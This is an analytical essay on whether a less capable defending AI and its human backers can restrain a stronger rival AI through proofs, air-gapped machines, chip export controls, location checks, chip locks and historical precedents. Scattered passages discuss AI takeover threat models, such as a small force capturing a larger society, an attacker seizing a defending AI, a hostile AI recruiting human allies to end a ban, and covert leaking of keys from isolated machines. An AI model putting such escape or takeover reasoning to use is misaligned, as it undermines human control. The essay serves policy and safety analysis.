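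These proofs are about mathematics, and they don't show how much work it takes to verify a program. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture states, but somebody has to write the specification for a DNA screening system from scratch. Green points out that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on how people word the theorem, and judging the wording often takes an expert. Szeider found that the statement OpenAI checked in Lean was correct but gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The difference did no harm there, but a similar gap in a security proof could leave out the attack that mattered. Writing and reading specifications may therefore become most of the work of verification.

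### Whether proofs can cover the world outside the computer

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending this approach to advanced AI as a whole. They argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails", limits on which actions can occur. Even an AI that nobody understands would have to prove that an action was safe before taking it. They consider this the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence. If they are right, a weaker defender could hold its position by checking proofs, without having to outthink a rival.

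Andrew Dickson disagrees, arguing in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, he adds, data about the starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough to prove anything strong about what happens next. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, also says that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories (quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI*, 2020).

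Supporters of provable safety reply that the limited use of formal methods so far is weak evidence about the future, because much more dangerous attackers will make strong guarantees more valuable and AI will make proofs easier to produce. They also point out that ordinary inspections and records are open to fraud, as when suppliers pass off defective aircraft parts as sound. But even a flawless proof about the records wouldn't show that the part delivered is the one the records describe.

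In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. His team used an automated method to extract the procedure a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved it correct for all numbers, including ones outside the training data. He also says that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. The comparison supports a weaker standard than proof, because drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which estimate risks but don't rule them out.

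Dickson's objection is strongest where the defender would most like a proof, as in DNA screening. Nobody can write a formal definition of a harmless DNA sequence, because harm depends on cells, people and what someone does with the molecule. A proof could show that the screening program rejects every sequence on a list of harmful ones, but not that the list is complete. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a broader set of methods but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

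### Cutting the connection

The defender can also keep important machines off every network. An attacker on the internet can't send commands to a disconnected computer, however good the attacker is at finding software flaws.

Isolating a computer is easy if it only stores things, such as a spare copy of a key, but harder if it has to answer orders every day. The defender could have staff carry each day's orders to the isolated computer on a memory stick and bring the approvals back. Orders would then wait up to a day, security fixes would arrive late, and the computer would still read files that attackers had written. If one of those files took control of the computer, even its yes-or-no answers could leak secrets. Each answer can convey one bit, so 128 answers are enough to leak a 128-bit key. A single false yes might also be enough to defeat the ban.

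Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control systems were not on the internet. It could spread on USB drives and used several zero-day flaws. Once inside, it changed the centrifuges' speeds while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Its makers, widely reported to be the United States and Israel, didn't need a live connection because they had planned its actions in advance, and they reportedly practised on similar centrifuges.

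Isolation keeps an attacker from observing the target and adjusting the attack, but a more capable attacker may need to do this less because it can rehearse on a copy and anticipate more of what could go wrong. Isolation still made the attack on Natanz slow and expensive, and Iran continued to enrich uranium afterwards. The false readings there also show why a defender needs some gauges that work independently of the computers they check. Instruments that report through those computers can't reveal that the computers have been taken over.

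### Which of the defender's tasks these methods protect

**Guarding keys** suits these methods best. The task is narrow enough to specify, a long key is hard to guess, and a small isolated device can hold it. The remaining dangers are an unexpected shortcut to finding the key, faulty hardware and the people with access. The defender can reduce the risk from people by splitting the key among five offices so that any three can reconstruct it. With a standard method, two offices together provably learn nothing about the key, so an attacker would have to rob or persuade three.

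**Controlling devices** can partly protect a weaker defender. A DNA synthesizer could be built to run only with a valid approval code, and a mathematical proof could show that the program checking the code works correctly. But the proof wouldn't stop someone from replacing the circuit board that runs the program, or from building a synthesizer without the check. The defender would also need seals, inspections and control over who can make the machines. Locks built into computer chips have the same weakness.

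These methods are little help in judging what a rival is building. The defender can use signatures to confirm that a report came from a particular meter and wasn't altered on the way, but not to establish that the meter was on the right cable or what the computers behind it were doing.

The defender might avoid some of this judgment by refusing every request that doesn't come with a proof. For example, a rival that wanted to run a program on restricted machines would have to prove that the program couldn't send data out, and the defender would only have to check the proof. This could work even against a far more capable rival, provided that the specification of what must be proved captured what mattered and the rival needed the defender's permission, which a laboratory working in secret on its own machines would not need.

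## Whether control of chips can hold back a stronger AI

Even a laboratory working in secret has to acquire chips. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized ones, running many copies takes more, and only a handful of companies can make them. A defender that controlled the supply could slow a more capable rival without understanding the rival's plans.

### Who holds each stage of the supply

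Chip production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia. Each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city.

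| Stage | Main holders | Rough time to build a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | 5 to 15 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | 3 to 5 years with the right machines, much longer without |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 to 5 years |
| Packaging | TSMC, with several smaller suppliers | 1 to 3 years |
| Data centres | Mostly American and Chinese companies | 1 to 3 years |
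| Power | Many utilities and equipment makers | Months to several years |

The times are rough judgments for a large state that spends heavily, based on how long similar projects have taken. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and reached mass production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

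Data-centre capacity is concentrated in a few states more than in a few companies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI systems. Electricity is the weakest place to apply pressure, because a state can generate its own.

A rival that wants to make its own chips needs every input, so the defender only has to refuse one. Lithography machines look like the best input to refuse, since they have one seller and would take the longest to replace. However, a rival refused the best version of an input can still use the second best. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. A rival could also buy or rent finished chips, and every seller would have to refuse to prevent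 this, since the rival needs only one.

The stages also differ in how quickly cutting off supply takes effect and how easily smugglers can get around it. Stopping sales of finished chips works within weeks, but chips are small and easy to smuggle. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and very hard to smuggle, but a factory that already has one can keep producing for years if somebody maintains it. Withholding maintenance by ASML's engineers is therefore another way to limit production. An earlier version of the Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have barred companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the later version would only require them to ask for American permission.

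None of this takes away the chips a rival already has, so refusing it new ones slows its growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose a rival owns 100,000 chips, can get no more, and loses half to faults over five years. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the remaining 50,000 chips can do what would have taken about 12 million at the start.

### Licences and the problem of rented chips

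A government can control the supply of chips by forbidding sales without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one. It grades chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets detailed conditions for exporting chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Before January 2026, BIS refused these exports by default. Now it considers each application separately if the seller certifies that American customers won't have to wait and that shipments to China won't exceed half of those to users in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips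 remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

A licence controls where a chip is first sent, but a company can also rent time on chips in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to restrict this. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres as one, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the limit. It can also apply to chips that are already installed, because an operator abroad needs permission to start using them for a restricted customer, according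 to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule also sets stricter duties for chip factories and packaging companies, because a rival could otherwise design its own chip and have it made by a foreign factory that didn't know who the real customer was. This happened to TSMC, which discovered in 2024 that chips it had made for another company had ended up in processors from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions.

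The rule has some gaps. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption for computing used only to recommend products or content. The same chips can also train a model, so someone has to check that the stated use is the real one. A rival could also rent just under the limit from each of 20 unconnected companies, for a total of 15,000 chips. These would be less useful than a single cluster for training one large model, but good enough for running thousands of copies of a model the rival already had.

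### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks are meant to catch chips that leave their approved destination. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who, with two colleagues, studied five kinds of check. They asked whether each was accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four standards.

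In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but no trick can make the reply arrive sooner. This is one of the few protections in which a less capable defender could rely on physics. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, such checks are feasible and fairly cheap because they could run in software. They are less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

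The physics only limits where the device that sends the reply can be. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could put it in a different device near the server while the chip works elsewhere. Even a correct location may reveal very little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one.

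Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. He still recommends inspections as a supplement, partly to follow up on suspicious results. He expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

### Locks built into the chip

A lock would go further and stop the chip from working. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed giving AI chips a secure component that could enforce an operating licence. The regulator would periodically sign a new licence with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop. This is the only method that could restrict chips a rival already has, though only if the lock was built in at the factory.

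The lock would have to survive for years in the hands of an owner who wants to break it, has the right tools and may have thousands of copies to practise on. Its software may also contain flaws. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could unlock every chip and perhaps also stop everyone else's, so an attacker that wants to capture the defender's position would have a strong reason to steal it.

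Buyers may also refuse chips that somebody else can switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged hidden controls in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Even a false rumour of such controls can give customers a reason to look for another supplier.

In early December 2026, no American law required either locks or location checks. Eastland reports that leaders in Congress had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would require tracking either a chip's location or its owner's inventory, but it would not require a lock. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gave the government up to a year to impose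 the requirement. That version also allowed "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand, a problem that would be familiar to nuclear inspectors.

On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where Nvidia's processors are. Nvidia and other companies had earlier said that tracking might be technically infeasible.

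### The American controls on China since 2022

These methods have had one long trial, against China rather than an AI system. The first broad controls date from October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls. A further round in December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. After that, it was harder to tell where the policy was heading.

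| Date | Change in American policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower limits that cover chips designed to avoid the first ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
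| November 2025 | One-year suspension of controls on affiliates of listed companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, new licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion | Tighter |

The H200 sales show that export licences can be a poor guide to how many chips a rival receives. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). None had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS still called exports "minimal".

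The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after Beijing had issued its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express) reports that about 600,000 H200s were by then in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Even chips Washington had approved might not reach their buyers, because Beijing was also restricting imports.

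By one estimate in Tavenner's article, smugglers also brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about half as many as BIS later approved. The number is very uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have found. The true total would be twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

Checks on legal buyers also failed in ways that took no great intelligence to exploit. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a company that BIS had approved. Reporters found the company's building empty, and the property managers had never heard of the company. A modest defending AI could have compared the order with the building's electricity use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export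 control battleground* attributes much of the smuggling problem to BIS's very limited resources, which an AI could also help with.

### Whether the controls delayed China or taught it to do without

Supporters of the controls can point to a remaining gap between Chinese and American models. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it gained full control of a browser component in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

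The test doesn't show what caused the gap, which could also reflect differences in talent, data or priorities. But Chinese developers have complained about access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) also expect H200 sales to relieve a shortage in the short term.

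Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips. James writes that these chips had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers learned to do more with less, while the grey market grew faster than the authorities could regulate it. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

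The two effects are hard to separate because we can't observe what China would have done without the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions, so it would have looked for substitutes anyway. It also kept restricting H200 imports after Washington allowed the sales, and Tang and Tran see no sign that the offer changed its plans. This counts against the idea that selling chips will keep a determined rival dependent, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect on how hard Beijing tried to find substitutes.

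Both readings may be right about different years. Refusing to sell chips leaves the rival with fewer now, but it also means the rival will stop needing the supplier sooner, so a defender's timing matters. Suppose a substitute takes 12 years to develop at an ordinary pace but only 7 after a refusal. A defender that refuses today has control for 7 years. If the truly dangerous systems will only appear in year 8, the defender would do better to wait until then to refuse. The rival would have finished two-thirds of the work by that point, and the rest would take a little over two years at the faster pace. The defender would have control for less time, but that time would begin when the dangerous systems appeared.

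The defender won't know which year that is. It could instead refuse very few customers, so that most buyers have no reason to pay for a substitute. But this makes the refusals easier to get around, since any permitted buyer could act as a middleman.

### If the firms and governments withdraw

An AI defender can't block a chip sale by itself. A factory has to turn down the order, a government has to punish the factory if it doesn't, and either may lose interest. Attackers don't need superhuman persuasion to make that happen. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed an earlier chip bill from the defense package. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

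How quickly the defender loses control depends on the method. With licences, it can happen in a day. The defender may go on recommending refusals, but the chips will ship once the government stops enforcing them. Location checks would keep producing reports for a while, but nobody would act on them.

Locks would last longest, because if chips stop working unless the defender renews their licences, the defender's supporters can't release the existing chips just by ignoring the defender. They would have to seize the signing key or break the lock. New chips without locks could still replace the old ones, perhaps within a few years. Hospitals and banks use the same chips as the defender's rivals, so the lock would give the defender power over them too, and a crash of the licensing system could shut them all down. States would probably insist on being able to override the lock, and an attacker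 could then target the override instead.

A coalition gives some protection against one member changing its policy. If the United States stopped restricting equipment, the Netherlands could still refuse to export ASML's machines. But if the United States allowed sales of finished chips, a Dutch refusal would do little to limit the rival's computing power in the next few years. A rival can also put pressure on members in return, for instance China through its control of rare earths.

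The holders could also cut off the defender. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. A defender running on rented models or chips could lose them just as suddenly. It should own the machines that run its most important work, which is easier for a modest-sized system.

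### How fast better algorithms use up a limit

Even a limit that everyone enforces becomes weaker as developers learn to get more from each chip. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by the same factor every year, then

years until a limit is used up = log(size of the limit) / log(yearly factor)

A "tenfold limit" here means the rival gets a tenth of the computing power it would need today to reach some dangerous level of ability.

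| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Tenfold limit lasts | Hundredfold limit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | A 2025 estimate by Epoch AI researchers from many benchmarks | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Low end of a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher of MIRI | 10 months | 1.7 years |
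| 60 | High end of Scher's estimate | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The first row uses a figure from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which reports that the computing power needed for 93% accuracy on a standard image test halved every nine months. The paper also reports that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is close to the second row, although part of the saving came from cheaper hardware.

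The higher estimates come from Scher, who measured *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly later developers can match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. Those developers know that it can be done, have better training data and may be able to learn from the leading model's answers. His figures therefore apply less well to a rival at the frontier, which would have nobody to copy. He also warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. Even the lower estimates may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains appear only in very large training runs. If so, a rival confined to small runs would improve much more slowly than the table implies, and the limit would last longer.

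The table also treats the danger as a fixed level of ability. Pilz and colleagues point out that greater efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the *access effect*), and also lets anyone with a given budget reach a higher level (the *performance effect*). Those with the most computing power benefit from both effects, so they keep their lead and usually discover new abilities first.

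Suppose the coalition behind the ban has ten times the rival's computing power, and both use the same algorithms, which improve threefold a year. After 2.1 years, the rival can do what the coalition could do at the start. But the coalition has improved too, so on this view the limit keeps the rival 2.1 years behind permanently. If the algorithms improve 60-fold a year instead, the delay is only seven months.

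Pilz and colleagues recommend using this interval to find dangerous abilities and prepare for them before others have them. For example, the coalition could have its best systems repair software or design air filters. But the defender considered here does not benefit automatically, because its makers keep its abilities modest, so its supporters have to use the larger computers on its behalf.

The delay helps less on tasks where performance beyond a certain level adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader with ten times the computing power has almost no advantage at this task. Designing a lethal pathogen may be similar. Once a rival's AI is good enough to design one, the rival can get the design even if the coalition's AI is better. Pilz and colleagues accept that biotechnology may strongly favor attackers.

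Both calculations assume that the rival must train its own model. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer can remove the barrier for everybody by publishing a model, and can't take it back. Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. If each parameter takes four bits, about ten H200 chips can hold them all in memory. The November 2026 limit on remote access applies only when a data centre supplies restricted customers with the equivalent of more than about 750 H200s.

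## What happened when weaker parties held fortresses, straits and scarce materials

Weaker sides have often relied on a wall, a strait or a scarce material to resist a stronger opponent. These older cases can show how a position holds up over decades, which the American chip controls can't because they are only four years old. For each case we can ask how the holder was weaker, what it could deny to others, and how long its position lasted. We can also ask whether the stronger side assaulted the position, bypassed it, captured it, found a substitute or struck a bargain.

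| Holder and position | Weaker in | What it could deny | Main response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine Empire, walls of Constantinople | Troops and money, by the end | Entry to the capital | Assault with heavy cannon | About 1,000 years, with one earlier loss |
| France, Maginot Line | Population | A direct attack from Germany | Bypass | The largest forts outlasted the campaign |
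| Aztec and Inca rulers, authority over their empires | Steel weapons, horses, immunity to European diseases | The obedience of their subjects | Capture | Days after the Spaniards arrived |
| Houthis, coast of the Red Sea | Ships, aircraft, money | Safe passage toward Suez | Airstrikes, detours, a partial bargain | Since November 2023, with pauses |
| Iran, coast of the Strait of Hormuz | Ships, aircraft, money | Safe passage out of the Gulf | Airstrikes, blockade, escorts, pipelines | Almost complete at first, partial since |
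| China, rare earths | Advanced chips, financial reach | Metals and magnets | Bargain, early work on substitutes | Since April 2025, partly suspended |

### The walls of Constantinople

In the early fifth century, the government of Emperor Theodosius II built a moat, an outer wall and a taller inner wall across the landward side of Constantinople. Water protected the other sides. The Avars failed to take the city in 626, and so did a large Arab army and fleet in 717–718. The first attackers to storm it were soldiers of the Fourth Crusade, who avoided the land walls in 1204 by using Venetian ships to get over the weaker walls along the harbour. The Byzantines recovered the city in 1261, when a small force slipped in while most of the garrison was away.

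By 1453, the Byzantine Empire had lost nearly everything outside Constantinople except part of southern Greece. Historians usually estimate that about 7,000 defenders faced 60,000 to 80,000 Ottoman troops. Sultan Mehmed II also had very large cannon made by a gunfounder named Orban. Orban had reportedly offered his services first to the Byzantine emperor, who couldn't afford him. His biggest gun threw stone balls of about half a tonne, but only about seven times a day, and each night the defenders filled the gaps in the walls with earth and timber. Mehmed's men also dragged about 70 ships overland into the harbour, behind the chain that closed its mouth, so the defenders had to guard another stretch of wall. The city fell after 53 days.

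The walls still had value against cannon, since the defenders held out for more than seven weeks while outnumbered about ten to one. But the walls' long record was evidence only about attackers without such guns, and anyone who used it in 1400 to estimate the city's safety would have been far too confident. Similarly, if a defending AI had stopped every attack for ten years, its record would be evidence only about the kinds of attackers it had faced, and would be a poor guide if a new kind appeared in the eleventh.

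The city had also lost much of the tax revenue and manpower its defense needed before the guns arrived, because the Ottomans had spent a century taking the land around it. The defending AI similarly depends on the states that pay for it and obey its decisions. An attacker could win those states over one at a time without touching the defender's servers.

### The Maginot Line

France built the Maginot Line, discussed earlier as a wall with a gap, so that fewer troops could hold its border with Germany. When construction began around 1930, France had about 41 million people and Germany had 65 million. In May 1940, German tanks came through the Ardennes forest, crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on the 13th and reached the English Channel a week later.

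The forts themselves did well. German troops captured some of the smaller ones, but none of the largest forts on that border before France signed an armistice on 22 June. The last garrisons gave up because the French command ordered them to, which no improvement to the forts could have prevented. Similarly, an AI that enforces a ban perfectly will still stop if the governments with authority over it surrender, and a well-designed defender probably should stop when its legitimate owners tell it to.

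The line also steered the Germans into Belgium, as its planners had hoped. French commanders sent their best armies there but misjudged where the main attack would come. A defender that blocks the most obvious route may have to guess which other route the attacker will take, and a less capable defender is likely to guess worse.

### How Cortés and Pizarro used captured rulers

Hernán Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand allies from Tlaxcala, a rival state. The city stood in a lake, and its people could trap an enemy by removing the bridges on the causeways. Cortés told the Spanish king that within about a week he had taken the ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner and begun to govern through him. Some historians doubt that he controlled Moctezuma for as long as he claimed.

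In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting in Cajamarca, with tens of thousands of Inca soldiers camped nearby. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and his subjects obeyed, bringing a huge ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards took the ransom and executed him the next year.

Capturing the Inca emperor was much easier than conquering his empire because the Spaniards could use a system of command that the Incas already obeyed instead of building their own. A defending AI has the same weakness if its approval alone releases every shipment of DNA, because an attacker that captured the AI could release them.

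By June 1520 the Aztecs had stopped obeying the captive Moctezuma and chosen a new ruler, and they drove Cortés out, inflicting heavy losses. A defending AI's makers could prepare a similar response by naming a successor system in advance and arranging for suppliers to ignore any approval from the old one once a second office has reported a break-in.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests as evidence about AI. He argues that a small force with a modest lead in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a far larger society. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo notes that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he calls them "suggestive".

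Historians object to crediting a few clever Spaniards with defeating empires, mainly because disease and local allies helped them. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new ruler and many of his commanders before Cortés returned. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor, which led to a civil war that Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors at the final siege in 1521. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons.

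After such criticism, Kokotajlo accepted that takeovers of this kind may require a society already in disarray. He thought this weakened his claim only a little, because disarray is fairly common and an AI might cause some itself. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

The objection about disease is sound, since an attacker can't count on an epidemic that spares its own side. A defender should find the one about allies less reassuring. If native armies did most of the fighting, the attacker's starting resources were a poor guide to what it could gather. An AI that wants to end a ban might likewise find an ally in anyone who resents it. The Spaniards also had better information, because Pizarro knew how Cortés had used Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had no reason to expect the same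 trick.

### The Houthis and the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that governs much of Yemen, have no navy comparable to their opponents'. But ships sailing from Asia to the Suez Canal have to pass close to their coast, through the Bab el-Mandeb strait. In November 2023, the Houthis began attacking merchant ships in response to Israel's war in Gaza. Schuler's *Suez Canal Traffic Stalls at 60% Below Normal* (2026) cites a Lloyd's List count of 99 attacks and hijackings by the end of September 2025. Industriemagazin's *Suezkanal zurück auf Null* (2026) reports four ships sunk and at least eight sailors dead since 2023.

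The effect on trade was much larger than those losses suggest. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) gives the weekly capacity of the container ships that used the canal, in units of one twenty-foot container:

| Period | Weekly capacity through the canal |
|---|---|
| Average for 2023 before the last week | 1,290,000 |
| Last week of 2023 | 330,000 |
| February 2024 to mid-2026 | 141,000 |
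| First two weeks of October 2026 | 753,000 |

Most of the missing ships sailed around Africa instead. The longer route raised world demand for container ships by about 10%. So the stronger side could bypass the position, but for more than two years it paid more for each voyage around Africa.

The United States and Britain bombed Houthi launch sites from January 2024, and the United States bombed them much more heavily for seven weeks in the spring of 2025. That campaign ended with a deal in which the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships, but they sank two other merchant ships that July. They suspended their attacks in November 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza. A hundred days after the last attack, traffic through the Suez Canal was still 60% below its 2023 level. War-risk insurance had fallen from 0.5% of a ship's value to 0.2%, which is still $200,000 for a ship worth $100 million.

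Since July 2026, the Houthis have aimed a narrower blockade at Saudi Arabia. According to Gulf News' *Bab al-Mandab ship traffic shows signs of recovery* (2026), they say other countries' ships may pass safely, and major container lines have been returning. But *Shipping lines return to Suez*, from the little-known outlet Mereja, cites a count of about 25 ships a day through the Bab el-Mandeb in late November, a third of the 2023 level. After three years, a far stronger group of navies had neither removed the threat nor restored normal traffic.

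### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran is also much weaker at sea and in the air than its main opponent, but its coast runs along the Strait of Hormuz, which is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader. Iran attacked merchant ships and laid mines, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero. American military leaders had warned President Trump that this might happen, but he expected Iran to give in first. The price of Brent crude, an oil benchmark, peaked at $126 a barrel.

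The United States responded by blockading Iran's ports in April. In June, the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades, but it collapsed in July after Iran struck more ships. In August, Iran seemed close to winning formal recognition of its position. Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) described the Trump administration as ready to concede that Iran and Oman would manage the strait.

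The stronger side then found ways around much of the problem. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount* describes tankers that switch off their location signals and the crews' phones, then cross at night in a lane near Oman that American forces protect. They pump their oil into other tankers waiting at a safe distance and go back for more. About a third of the region's oil exports bypass the strait through pipelines to ports in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

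| Measure | Before the war | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships through the strait each day | About 138 | About 32 with American help, and a few others |
| Gulf crude exports by all routes, barrels a day | 15 to 16 million | About 13 million |
| Iranian oil stored outside the region, barrels | 136 million | None |

The ship count comes from Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), and the other figures from Daily Sabah. Trackers disagree about the recovery because they count different fuels and countries. Ghaddar and Adomaitis, in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*, put crude and a similar light oil at 88% of prewar levels, but their figure includes Oman, whose main ports lie outside the strait.

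Oil volumes recovered much more than ship traffic did because the largest tankers carry about 2 million barrels each, so four or five loads a day make up two-thirds of 13 million barrels. The number of attempts a defender stops can therefore be a misleading measure of its success. A defender that blocks three-quarters of a rival's chip purchases has achieved little if the remaining quarter contains most of the chips.

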